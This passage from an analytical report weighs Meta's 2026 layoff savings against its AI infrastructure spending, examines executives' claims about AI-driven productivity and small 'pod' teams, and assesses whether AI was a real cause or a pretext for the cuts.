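Reuters did not report how Crockett calculated his estimate. A 20% cut would affect roughly 15,800 people, so $6 billion is about $380,000 each, which is plausible for Meta. In the first half of 2025, Meta's share awards cost about $235,000 per employee at an annual rate, before salaries, bonuses and benefits. The people Meta laid off may have cost less than the average, because a small number of very highly paid researchers raise it.

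Crockett also expected a 20% cut to raise adjusted core earnings by 5%. Core earnings usually means profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so the 5% gain is calculated before deducting most of the yearly cost of the servers and data centres that the layoffs were supposed to offset.

At $380,000 each, the 8,000 layoffs of May save about $3 billion a year, which can look trivial or significant depending on the comparison:

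- It is about 2% of $140 billion, the middle of Meta's October forecast for capital expenditure in 2026.
- It is about 12% of one year's depreciation on that $140 billion, if all of it goes on equipment that lasts 5.5 years. Buildings last longer, so the real depreciation would be lower and the share higher.
- It is more than a third of the recent increase in depreciation. Meta recorded $12.4 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the first half of 2026, against $8.2 billion a year earlier, an increase of about $8 billion at a yearly rate.

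The 2% figure understates the saving because it compares one year of wages with equipment that Meta will use for several years. Over 5.5 years the layoffs would save nearly $17 billion, which is again 12% of the $140 billion. But Meta keeps buying servers. If it spent another $140 billion in 2027, depreciation on the two years' purchases would be about $51 billion a year, while the layoffs would still save $3 billion a year, or only 6% of that.

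Severance also delays the savings. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs for the May round, or nearly $150,000 per person, equal to almost five months of savings. People began leaving the payroll in late July, so the savings would take until about the end of the year to cover the severance. On these assumptions, the layoffs barely reduced Meta's costs in 2026, and the net savings begin in 2027.

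Meta pays its staff partly in shares. Those shares reduce profit but not free cash flow, because Meta hands over stock instead of money. If half of the $380,000 is in shares, the layoffs add only about $1.5 billion a year to free cash flow. The argument that job cuts help pay for AI is therefore stronger for profit than for cash.

The saving is larger if it includes the other people who left and were not replaced. Headcount fell by 12,090 from December to September, which would save about $4.6 billion a year at the same average cost, and people who resign usually get no severance. Meta also avoided up to $2.3 billion a year in planned spending by leaving 6,000 roles unfilled, although some of those roles may have belonged to people who had already left. The $4.6 billion is only about 3% of the year's capital expenditure.

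### Spending and cash flow after January

In April Meta raised both ends of its January forecast for capital expenditure by $10 billion, to a range of $125 billion to $145 billion. It did so mainly because components, particularly memory, had become more expensive, and to a lesser extent because of the cost of data centres for future years. Most of the increase therefore bought Meta no extra computing in 2026. The extra $10 billion was more than Meta would save in three years from the layoffs it had confirmed the week before.

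Meta then raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October, leaving the top at $145 billion. By October the midpoint was $15 billion higher than in January, equal to about five years of savings from the job cuts.

| Meta in 2026, in billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating profit | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
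| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 41% | 31% | 20% |
| Cash from running the business | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's business generated about $32 billion to $33 billion of cash in each of the three quarters. Free cash flow fell because capital expenditure rose by $15 billion a quarter. Third-quarter free cash flow had been $10.6 billion a year earlier.

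The pressure on Meta's cash was likely to grow. The company spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, so its October forecast implied spending about $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three. Unless the business suddenly generated far more cash, free cash flow would fall well below zero.

The fall in operating profit is a poorer measure of AI costs because Meta's third-quarter expenses included a $9.89 billion charge for an August settlement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. Without the charge, operating profit would have been about $22.9 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is 35% of revenue, compared with 40% a year earlier. The charge therefore accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point drop in operating margin, and other costs, including AI, for about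 five.

Those other costs were still rising quickly. Meta (2026) reported that its total expenses for the quarter were 68% higher than a year before. Without the legal charge, they would have risen 36%, well above the 26% growth in revenue.

Meta deducted the settlement charge from profit at once but will pay the states over the next decade. With a server, Meta pays first and deducts the cost from profit later. The settlement therefore probably had little to do with the negative free cash flow, which came mainly from the AI build-out. It also cannot explain the May layoffs, which came before it, although Meta had warned in April that lawsuits over young users might cause a material loss.

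By October, Meta forecast total expenses of $175 billion to $179 billion for 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*. Without that legal charge and another $2.4 billion of legal charges from the second quarter, the forecast would be about $163 billion to $167 billion, which is within the range Meta gave in January. The company had raised its spending on equipment without raising its underlying expenses for the year. Layoffs can explain little of this, because severance used up most of their savings in 2026. A bigger reason is that equipment bought late in the year adds little depreciation before January.

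### Whether the saving is too small to matter

One objection to the view that job cuts help pay for AI is that saving $3 billion a year cannot fund a $140 billion programme. Meta had much larger sources of money.

| Source of money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash from running the business, first half of 2026 | 64.1 |
| New long-term debt, second quarter of 2026 | 24.9 |
| Share buybacks made in the first half of 2025 and not repeated in 2026 | 22.9 |
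| Estimated yearly saving from the May layoffs | 3.0 |

Buying back fewer shares was the simplest of these. Meta spent nothing on buybacks in the first half of 2026, which kept more money in the company than the layoffs would save in seven years, without cutting any jobs. Li said Meta was deliberately moving towards "a greater mix of debt" for long-lived infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). On the July call, Li also described outside capital as a supplement to cash from the business, and cited a new venture with the investment company BlackRock to build a data centre in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026).

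Meta also could have paid for its servers without laying off 8,000 people. At the end of June it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities, more than its $83.7 billion of long-term debt.

The reply is that a small recurring saving matters more when there is little cash left over. One quarter's share of the roughly $3 billion saving is about $760 million, close to Meta's free cash flow of $784 million in the second quarter. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because almost any sum looks large beside a number close to zero. Part of the saving would also come from granting employees fewer shares, which would not affect free cash flow.

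The reply is stronger when it is about debt. If half of the saving is cash, Meta would have an extra $1.5 billion a year, enough to pay 5% interest on $30 billion of debt, which is more than it borrowed in the second quarter. The actual interest rate may differ, and Meta would still have to repay the loans, but a company that borrows to fund its data centres has a good reason to want lower running costs.

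Meta's promise of higher operating profit in 2026 is another reason to think the job cuts help pay for AI. In October Meta still expected to keep that promise, but only if the $9.89 billion legal charge was excluded. Without the charge, its revenue and expense forecasts implied an operating profit of roughly $86 billion to $93 billion, compared with $83.3 billion in 2025. The low end of that range is less than $3 billion above the 2025 figure. The layoffs could add little to operating profit in 2026, but they would help in 2027, when far more of the new equipment would be adding to depreciation.

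Meta had other ways to save a few billion dollars. In October it expected Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and around $15 billion in 2027, as it moved investment towards AI and other priorities. The smaller loss would save $3 billion to $4 billion, about as much as the May layoffs, although savings from any layoffs at Reality Labs would count towards both figures.

Meta was spending more on both of the budgets that Zuckerberg described as competing, which is a bigger difficulty for his account. In July Li listed employee pay first among the causes of higher expenses, ahead of infrastructure. She said that, apart from severance, pay grew because of technical hires, particularly AI specialists. The cost of shares given to employees rose from $9.0 billion in the first half of 2025 to $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That $4.7 billion increase was larger than a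 full year's savings from the layoffs. In effect, some of the savings from laying off 8,000 people were going to better-paid employees.

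## The view that AI lets smaller teams do the work

Employing fewer people and paying each of them more makes sense if AI lets each one do much more. Zuckerberg made a version of that argument to investors on 28 January 2026. At the end of his prepared remarks, he predicted that this would be the year "AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work". He said Meta was investing in AI tools so that individuals could get more done, while flattening its teams and "elevating individual contributors" (employees who do not manage anyone). He then said that "a single very talented person" could now complete projects that used to need big teams, a remark Reuters quoted in March.

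Nobody on the call mentioned layoffs. In Meta's transcript, Zuckerberg describes the change as a way to "get a lot more done" and have more fun doing it. Shmulik, the Bernstein analyst, asked whether investors should expect progress by the end of the year. Zuckerberg replied that employees who had adopted agents were already significantly more productive. He also said there was a big gap between people who used them well and people who did not. He expected output to accelerate but would not predict in which quarter.

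Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* connected these remarks to the pressure on Meta to justify its AI spending. Zuckerberg was betting that the spending would bring returns from the company's own workforce as well as from its products and advertising. Higher output per employee can benefit investors through faster growth or lower wage costs, but Zuckerberg spoke almost entirely about growth.

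In January, Zuckerberg and his top executives devised Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, at their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee it, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, an August Reuters investigation. Reuters based this account on an internal planning document and three people familiar with the project. The document is better evidence of what executives believed than an earnings call, because they did not write it for investors.

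In April, Zuckerberg also told investors that Meta would support its most productive people partly by "streamlining our teams so they aren't bigger than they need to be" (*First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, asked how much of the 10% staff cut came from AI efficiencies and how much from a need to "stay fit". Li did not give a split. She said Meta did not know what its optimal size would be, and that it leaned towards using AI to build more products than before.

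The next day Zuckerberg told employees that getting them to work more efficiently with AI was not driving the layoffs. In public and to their staff, Meta's executives linked AI to smaller teams in general but avoided citing it as the reason for these 8,000 job cuts.

### Li's figures for engineers

On the January call, Li said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. Most of the gain came from coding agents, which engineers adopted much more widely in the last quarter of that year. Among "power users" of AI coding tools, output rose 80% in a year. Li expected growth to speed up over the following half-year.

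Li did not say what Meta counted as output. A software company can count lines of code, changes to its code, completed tasks or finished features, and the choice matters more when agents write the code. An engineer who used to make one large change might let an agent make ten small ones that add up to the same feature. Output would then be ten times higher if the company counted code changes, but the same if it counted features. At Meta, code changes later rose far faster than new features.

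The gains were also uneven. If a quarter of the engineers were power users, and everyone started from the same output, the other three-quarters would have gained only about 13%. That would fit Zuckerberg's remark about the gap between good and poor users of agents, and it would favour keeping fewer, stronger engineers over trimming every team equally. Still, AI may not have caused all of the power users' 80% gain. Engineers who spent the year building something new would have used the coding tools heavily, but they would have written more code than usual even without them.

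Zuckerberg described far larger gains, telling investors in April that one or two people were sometimes building in a week what would have taken dozens of people months. If "dozens" means 24 people and "months" means two, that is a gain of about a hundredfold. Such cases may be real, but they must have been rare, because the average gain was 30%, and they are a poor basis for deciding how many people a company needs.

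One of Meta's internal targets for the first half of 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for over three-quarters of the code they committed, or saved to a project's permanent record, according to the news aggregator Particle News. If all engineers committed the same amount of code, meeting the target would mean that AI wrote at least about 49% of it, even if the remaining engineers never used AI.

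Internal guidance tied performance reviews to the impact employees achieved with AI. Engineers can meet a target for AI-written code by having agents write more code, whether or not anyone needs it, so the target measures adoption of the tools rather than useful work. The target also makes code volume a less reliable measure of output, because it gives employees a reason to produce more code.

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, Zuckerberg said AI was speeding up product development and named Instagram Instants and two standalone apps, Forum for Facebook groups and Seller for its marketplace. New apps are better evidence than code counts because people outside the company can use them. But three launches prove little without figures for how many employees built each one and how long similar apps used to take.

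### Pods, builders and fewer managers

An internal post titled the AI-Native Playbook set out the plan for reorganising teams, according to The Next Web's account of the Reuters investigation. Pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder".

In a conventional team, a product manager might write a plan, a designer draw the screens and an engineer write the code, each waiting for the one before. A builder would do some of all three jobs with the help of AI agents. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wanted teams to skip written proposals and go straight to working prototypes, Business Today reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In a memo about agents, Bosworth wrote that employees' role was to "direct, review and help them improve". He added that some tasks would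 soon not need people at all.

Small teams also spend less time coordinating. Fifteen people form 105 pairs who may have to keep each other informed, while four people form six. Part of a pod's advantage therefore comes from its small size rather than from AI, although without AI four people would struggle to cover the specialties of fifteen.

Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, and layers of middle management would disappear. The top of that range matches the target Fortune had mentioned in March. At the usual 7 to 15 employees per manager, 1,000 employees need 67 to 143 direct managers, compared with 20 to 33 at the playbook's ratio.

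A unit head who spoke with each of 40 people for half an hour a week would spend 20 hours on those conversations. Under the playbook, human-resources staff and "AI systems" would help, and "agent-assisted analysis" would set daily priorities, which is usually a large part of a middle manager's job. Meta declined to explain what the AI systems were.

Meta may have removed too many managers. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September, after a year of telling managers to code, the company was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again. Evidence from one division is limited, but it suggests that AI had not taken over everything managers did there.

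Meta took the idea for this structure partly from startups in Asia. Chief data officer Alex Schultz and head of product Naomi Gleit visited the region in 2025 and admired how companies there had organised themselves around AI, three people told Reuters. Gleit said practices in Meta's Singapore office had also "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", and that many of the ideas came from employees rather than executives. Meta commissioned research into AI startups and then tried the structure.

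One pilot covered about 1,000 people in Reality Labs' developer tools department. They received the titles AI Builder, AI Pod Lead or AI Org Lead, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted pods by June. Parts of the company kept the pods after Zuckerberg called off the second round of layoffs, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*.

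The comparison with startups has a weakness, as Gergely Orosz points out in *The Pulse*, part of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. AI startups stay small by hiring slowly and have not had to make mass layoffs. Meta was trying to shrink teams that already ran large products, and to do it in about a year. The people who left took their knowledge of those products with them.

Orosz also argues that a team needs at least six engineers to share on-call duty. In a pod of four, each person would be on call at least every fourth week, and with one on holiday and another ill, two people would do everything. Pods in the same unit could share the duty, but the engineer on call would then often have to repair another pod's code. Agents can explain unfamiliar code, which makes this less of a problem than it would have been a few years ago, but someone still has to judge whether the repair is safe.

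### From higher output to fewer people

Suppose Meta has 100 engineers and each one's output rises by 30%. Meta can then do the same work with 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 engineers, which is 23% fewer. The reduction is smaller than 30% because each engineer who leaves takes away 1.3 times the old output. In general, if output per person rises by a fraction *g*, the number of people needed for the same work falls by a fraction *g* ÷ (1 + *g*).

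| Rise in output per person | People needed for the work of 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, Li's average | 77 | 23% |
| 80%, Li's figure for power users | 56 | 44% |
| 150% | 40 | 60% |
| 275%, a pod of four replacing a team of 15 | 27 | 73% |

Li's average is far too low for a typical pod to replace a typical team. Even the smallest change in the playbook, from a team of ten to a pod of five, requires each person's output to double. Executives also studied cutting some teams by as much as 60%. After a cut that size, each remaining person would have to produce two and a half times as much for the team to keep all its work. The executives were probably counting on agents to improve quickly, as Li was when she forecast faster growth.

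However, a company can introduce pods without cutting anyone. The 1,000 people in the Reality Labs pilot could form 200 to 333 pods and take on more projects. The spread of pods to 11 units therefore shows that Meta was serious about the new way of working, but not how many jobs the change removed.

The 23% figure also assumes that Meta wants the same amount of work as before. If it wants 10% more, it needs 85 of the 100 engineers, and if it wants 30% more, it needs all of them. In 2025 Meta apparently wanted much more, because its headcount grew by 6% while output per engineer was rising. If the number of engineers grew at the same rate, their total output rose by about 38%. In May 2026, Meta also reassigned about 7,000 employees to other work instead of laying them off.

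Erik Meijer, a former engineering director at Meta, argued that users could not absorb ten times as many new features, so the logical alternative was to reduce headcount, according to Daily AI News. His argument is persuasive for features that people have to notice and learn, but less so for the systems that choose ads and posts, which can improve without users learning anything. Raising Meta's 2025 ad revenue by 1% would bring in almost $2 billion a year, about two-thirds of the estimated saving from the May layoffs. Such improvements may get harder to find as engineers use up the best ideas, but Meta had a strong reason to keep looking for them.

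Higher output also has to mean more finished, useful work. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI halves the time spent writing code, the same work takes 80% of a week, so the engineer can finish 25% more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the engineer could finish only 67% more, which is too little for five people to replace ten. Pods on the scale of the playbook therefore make sense only if AI also takes over much of the planning, testing and review.

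Meta also has to pay for the AI. In July Li listed "third-party AI token costs", the fees for using other companies' models, among the main reasons Meta's expenses had risen. Some of that money probably went on employees' coding tools. If so, smaller teams would save Meta less than the wages of the people who left.

### Zuckerberg's August essay

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg considered how smaller teams could affect overall employment. He expected "an abundance of jobs" because people always find new problems to work on and AI would make it easier to start a business. He thought the transition would be much harder if the leading AI companies were those focused on automating office work. He said Meta was building AI to help individuals do more.

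One of his arguments is that computing power will be finite however intelligent AI becomes, so using it to automate a job means not using it for something else. If AI can invent very valuable things, companies will do better to use it for invention and leave existing jobs to people. For example, if the computing power needed to replace a $380,000 employee could instead help develop a product that earns $1 million, replacing the employee would be the worse choice.

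The argument depends on computing staying scarce. A company with enough computing can both develop its products and replace employees. Meta was short of computing in 2026, but it was spending up to $145 billion that year, largely to get more. Its employees are also unusually expensive, so automating their work is more attractive than automating most jobs.

"Company sizes may shrink", Zuckerberg wrote, as they did when technology companies succeeded industrial giants, but there would be more companies. TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI May Shrink Companies* took this to mean that companies may need fewer workers without causing mass unemployment. For total employment to hold steady, new companies have to add jobs as fast as the old ones cut them. If ten companies of 1,000 people each halve their staff, ten new companies of 500 have to hire the people who leave. Zuckerberg acknowledged that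 adapting would be challenging.

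## The view that AI is a convenient reason for cuts with other causes

Several economists and investors doubted that AI was the real reason for the layoffs of 2026, although Zuckerberg's essay presented it as the reason companies may shrink. They suspected companies of AI-washing, which means attributing decisions, such as layoffs, to AI when they have other causes. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is.

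According to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, used the term for companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. This can be true of only some of a company's layoffs. If a company lays off 8,000 people and would have laid off 5,000 without AI, then AI explains only the other 3,000.

### The case for a pretext

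*Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) covers a podcast interview with Andreessen, a venture capitalist who joined Meta's board in 2008. He said that essentially every large company was overstaffed, by at least 25% and in many cases by 75%, after hiring too many people in the wake of the pandemic, and that AI now gave them all a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs.

A company that is overstaffed by 25% employs 125 people to do the work of 100, so it could dismiss a fifth of them and still do the same work. Andreessen was talking about large companies in general, so it means little that the minimum cut in the March report was the same fraction. He also invests in AI companies, which gives him a reason to play down the fear that AI destroys jobs.

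Andreessen also argued that AI could not have caused the layoffs because, until December 2025, it was not good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. This is a reasonable objection to attributing 2025 layoffs to AI, but it is weaker for Meta, which made its large cut in May 2026.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, thought some of the announcements were spin. AI is "the kind of thing investors want to hear", he said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*. He argued that language models can replace single tasks but not whole jobs, and that redesigning work around them is slow and often expensive. Steve Boese, who advises companies on human resources, called AI a "convenient scapegoat" in Human Resources Director's *In the new layoff era, AI is the ‘scapegoat’*. He said most companies were guessing at the productivity gains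 they used to justify cuts.

In a comment published by Logothetis in *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*, Umar Ruhi, a professor at the University of Ottawa, described the layoffs as a mix of genuine restructuring around AI and AI-washing. He said changes of strategy and a rebalancing of costs were behind the AI-washing.

This charge is hard to apply to Meta, because its executives gave mainly financial reasons for the layoffs. Meta had not presented the May cuts as productivity gains, although Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter suggested in the University of Sydney article that it "may just be repackaging earlier failures as AI-driven productivity gains". A critic would have to argue instead that the cost of AI was the pretext, and that Meta would have cut these jobs even if it had been spending far less on data centres.

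### Other reasons Meta had to cut staff

Meta had resumed hiring, and its staff grew 8% in the year to September 2025. By September 2026 it had reversed all its net hiring of 2024 and 2025. Its headcount would be much the same if its only aim had been to undo that hiring.

Over-hiring was a better explanation in 2022 than in 2026, though. In 2022 Meta's headcount grew by 20% while its revenue fell slightly. In 2025 headcount grew by 6% and revenue by 22%, so revenue per employee rose considerably. Gad Levanon, an economist who studies the labour market, told Human Resources Director that employment was shrinking in some sectors while revenue and profits grew. He increasingly put this down to technology rather than over-hiring during the pandemic.

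Virtual reality is a more convincing alternative cause for some of the cuts. Meta's Reality Labs division was losing billions of dollars a year and had 15,000 employees in January 2026. Meta cut jobs that month and also shut several studios that made virtual-reality games, according to The Next Web (2026). It described the spring round of cuts as "right-sizing" the division, which is an ordinary business reason.

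Reality Labs was probably too small to account for most of the May round. Dismissing a quarter of the division's 15,000 people would have accounted for 3,750 of the 8,000 cuts, less than half. The division's losses are also hard to separate from AI spending as a cause of the layoffs, since Meta was moving investment from virtual reality to AI. A Reality Labs engineer might have lost a job because headsets sold badly, because Meta wanted the money for servers, or both.

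Meta also regularly dismissed people it rated as poor performers. In February 2025 it dismissed about 3,600 of them, roughly 5% of its staff, but it intended to refill the jobs, and its headcount rose that year. In 2026 it closed thousands of open roles and let headcount fall. Weak ratings may explain why Meta picked some of the people it laid off in May, but not why it wanted fewer employees.

Lance Haun, who runs a research and advisory firm, told Human Resources Director that companies now had an incentive with investors to "fire loud, hire quiet". Hiring used to signal success, he said, but now it might push a share price down. Meta's shares rose after the March report.

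Meta, however, confirmed the layoffs only after employees had read about them in the press. A company that wanted praise for replacing people with AI would have announced the plan itself, as the payments company Block did.

### Amazon, Block and Atlassian

Three other technology companies made large cuts in the first months of 2026, and they differed in how much they attributed to AI.

Amazon confirmed 16,000 job cuts in January, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it wanted fewer layers of management and less bureaucracy. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors the previous October that an earlier round was not really driven by AI, at least not yet.

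Block cut about 4,000 people in February, roughly 40% of its staff, and its shares jumped the next day. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Dorsey also conceded, as Angelo reports, that over-hiring was behind some of the cuts.

The software company Atlassian laid off about 10% of its staff in March. Oreskovic wrote that the company cited AI for the decision, while Riemer and Peter put it among the companies that evoked AI "without outright blaming it". Readers can therefore disagree about whether the same announcement counts as an AI layoff, which makes such layoffs hard to count.

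### How many layoffs companies attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Its report for November, which Blumenfeld (2026) wrote up in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of these, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026).

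| Period in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

In the same 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, about 5% of the total. The share has more than quadrupled, partly because other layoffs fell, notably in government, but the number of cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160%.

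The monthly figures are very uneven, with May and November together accounting for 42% of the year's AI total. AI's usefulness does not change that much from month to month, so the swings must come mostly from a few large announcements and the wording employers chose for them. For example, Meta's 8,000 layoffs would make up nearly 6% of the year's AI total if Challenger filed them under AI, but they would not be counted there if Challenger read Meta's phrase "offset the other investments" as ordinary cost-cutting.

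Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the count records employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what caused each cut. It would be too high if companies were AI-washing, or blaming AI for cuts with other causes, and too low if they replaced people with software without saying so or did not refill jobs when people left. At least 2,400 people left Meta without being replaced in the first nine months of 2026, and a count of announced layoffs misses them.

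Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) warns that Challenger's report does not separate immediate layoffs from later ones.

Economists who look at employment itself have found much smaller effects. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, saw no sign in the data that AI was upsetting the job market. In an October 2025 study, the lab had used the US government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, based on the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than over a similar stretch of the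 early internet years, and some of that shift had begun before the release.

In an August 2025 Stanford University study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a clearer effect in a narrower group. They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after they controlled for firm-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Slower hiring of beginners can produce this result without any layoffs, so the finding is weak evidence about experienced staff like many of those Meta dismissed.

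Matthew Martin of the consulting firm Oxford Economics told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that both layoffs and hiring had risen in the information sector, which includes many software developers. That looks more like companies changing whom they employ than replacing people with software in bulk.

These studies make it unlikely that AI caused a large share of US layoffs, but they cannot show what happened at one company. Eight thousand people are too few to show up in national statistics, and Meta had gone much further in using AI agents than the average employer.

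### Which jobs went, who did the work and whom Meta hired

Evidence about which jobs a company cuts, what happens to the work, and whether the company later hires others to do it can help show whether AI caused the cuts or was a pretext for them.

The software company Salesforce offers a simple comparison. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it needed "less heads" after it cut 4,000 people from customer support, according to Fortune. Benioff named one kind of work, so an outsider can check whether software now answers the customers. Meta's May layoffs were spread much more widely. The units facing cuts included Reality Labs, recruiting, sales, global operations and the division that runs Facebook (Quartz, 2026).

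Ruhi thought the choice of jobs pointed to AI. He wrote that AI tends to replace people rather than help them in recruiting, sales, content operations and middle management. But cuts to recruiters are poor evidence for this, because a company needs fewer recruiters whenever it hires less. Meta also cut recruiters disproportionately in 2022, when nobody claimed that AI was doing their work.

Engineers are a better test, since Li's productivity figures were about them. Gergely Orosz estimated in *The Pulse* that Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers in May, the same share as across the company. If executives had chosen jobs according to how much of the work AI could do, they should have cut a larger share of engineers. But Orosz also wrote that infrastructure and product teams lost another 20% to 30% of their engineers, whom Meta reassigned to work on AI training data. Those teams shrank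 by around a third, which is hard to explain unless executives either expected AI to do much of the missing engineers' work or were willing to let the work suffer.

AI did not make up for the missing staff everywhere. According to Orosz, some teams that had lost 30% to 40% of their people struggled with their workloads, and some of the engineers who moved were those who knew the systems best. Orosz had spoken to such teams but did not say how many there were, so the problem may have been limited to the worst-hit parts of the company. The overloaded teams are evidence that AI had not already replaced the missing people, but not that it was a pretext for the cuts, because a company that sincerely expected too much of its AI agents would also end up with overloaded teams.

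Riemer and Peter proposed watching what companies do next. They wrote that if Meta and others hired people with different skills and became more capable, that would favour the view that AI is useful, but if companies simply pocketed the savings, "the cynics were right". The second half of this test does not work well, because a company whose AI had taken over the work would also pocket the savings.

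If Meta advertised the same jobs again, that would be stronger evidence for this view. After the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, it added back more than half as many jobs as it had cut, but headcount reached its low point only about six months after Zuckerberg announced the second round. The September 2026 figure came five months after Meta confirmed the May layoffs, which is too early to show whether the pattern will repeat. Meta's hiring of AI specialists in the meantime is weak evidence either way, because it is equally consistent with a real change in the skills the company needed and a decision to move money from one group of employees to another.

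### Layoffs based on a mistaken belief

Meta's private planning is the strongest evidence against the view that AI was a pretext. Executives put AI at the centre of Project OT when they were writing for one another, with no outside audience to persuade. In public, Meta talked mainly about costs and, if anything, gave AI less credit than it had in its plans, which is the reverse of AI-washing.

AI can cause layoffs even if it can't do the work. Suppose a supermarket dismisses its cashiers because it expects self-checkout machines to replace them, but the machines keep breaking down and it has to hire the cashiers back. The machines were still the reason for the dismissals. Levanon called such cuts "anticipatory layoffs", in which employers let people go now because they expect not to need them in a few months or a year. This weakens Andreessen's argument about timing, because executives who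 planned layoffs in January could have been acting on what they thought AI would do by the end of the year.

Riemer and Peter favoured a slightly different explanation, that executives believe AI will change how people build software but do not know how. They cut staff, expect the same output, and leave the remaining teams to work out how to achieve it with AI. Overloading some teams is part of this approach. Riemer and Peter noted that Google had claimed a 10% gain in engineering speed, which would roughly match the cuts of 7% to 10% at several companies. The match is poor at Meta, where Li had reported a 30% gain, enough to justify a much larger cut among engineers if Meta wanted only the same amount of work.

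Orosz suspected that Zuckerberg was also acting partly out of fear that a small company built around AI might overtake Meta. Facebook had overtaken Myspace, a rival social network with about twice as many employees, in 2008. This is a guess, but it would explain why a highly profitable company was in such a hurry.

An executive can sincerely believe in AI and still have older motives for cutting staff. In early 2024, when AI agents could do far less of an engineer's work, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's leaner structure would be permanent. The company then hired more than 11,000 additional people. By 2026 he had a new reason to want the leaner company he had already promised, so some of the 8,000 might have lost their jobs even without Project OT.

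## Whether the 20% was a plan or a scenario

Most of what outsiders know about Project OT comes from the Reuters investigation of 26 August 2026, which can also be used to check the March report. Katie Paul, who wrote the investigation, was one of the three reporters on the March story. She used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and spoke to more than 20 people with knowledge of Meta, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*.

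The leaked documents are much stronger evidence than the word of three unnamed people, although whoever leaked them may have picked the most dramatic ones. The two stories are not fully independent, because some of the people who spoke to Reuters in March may have spoken to Paul again. Meta's own response is therefore a useful second check.

### What executives planned

Meta had begun trying out pods the year before the January retreat in Hawaii. Under Project OT, it would reorganise in two rounds, in May and November. It would offer some employees jobs in new units, lay off others, close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

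| Part of the plan | What Reuters cited | What Meta said in August |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees | One planning document and three people | Confirmed the project, but described it as cutting costs, redesigning teams and moving staff to priority work |
| Two rounds, in May and November | Planning documents | Confirmed |
| Many teams might shrink by as much as 60% | Two of the three people | Confirmed the figure, for certain teams only |
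| Cuts as large as those of three years earlier, or larger | A document with one human-resources executive's projection | Had not worked out the size of the second round |

The 60% covered both rounds together, according to Outlook Business, so no team would have had to shrink that much in May alone.

The human-resources executive's projection is the only known figure for the whole company. The executive compared the planned cuts with those of 2022 and 2023, which *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* puts at around 25%. A quarter of Meta's 78,865 employees would be about 19,700 people. If the executive meant the same number of people as in 2022 and 2023, about 21,000, the share would be nearly 27%. Both percentages are above the 20% in the March report.

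However, one executive's projection does not show that Meta had decided on the cuts. The projection may also have included the poor performers whom Meta meant to push out, and companies do not always count those departures as layoffs.

### Meta's explanation

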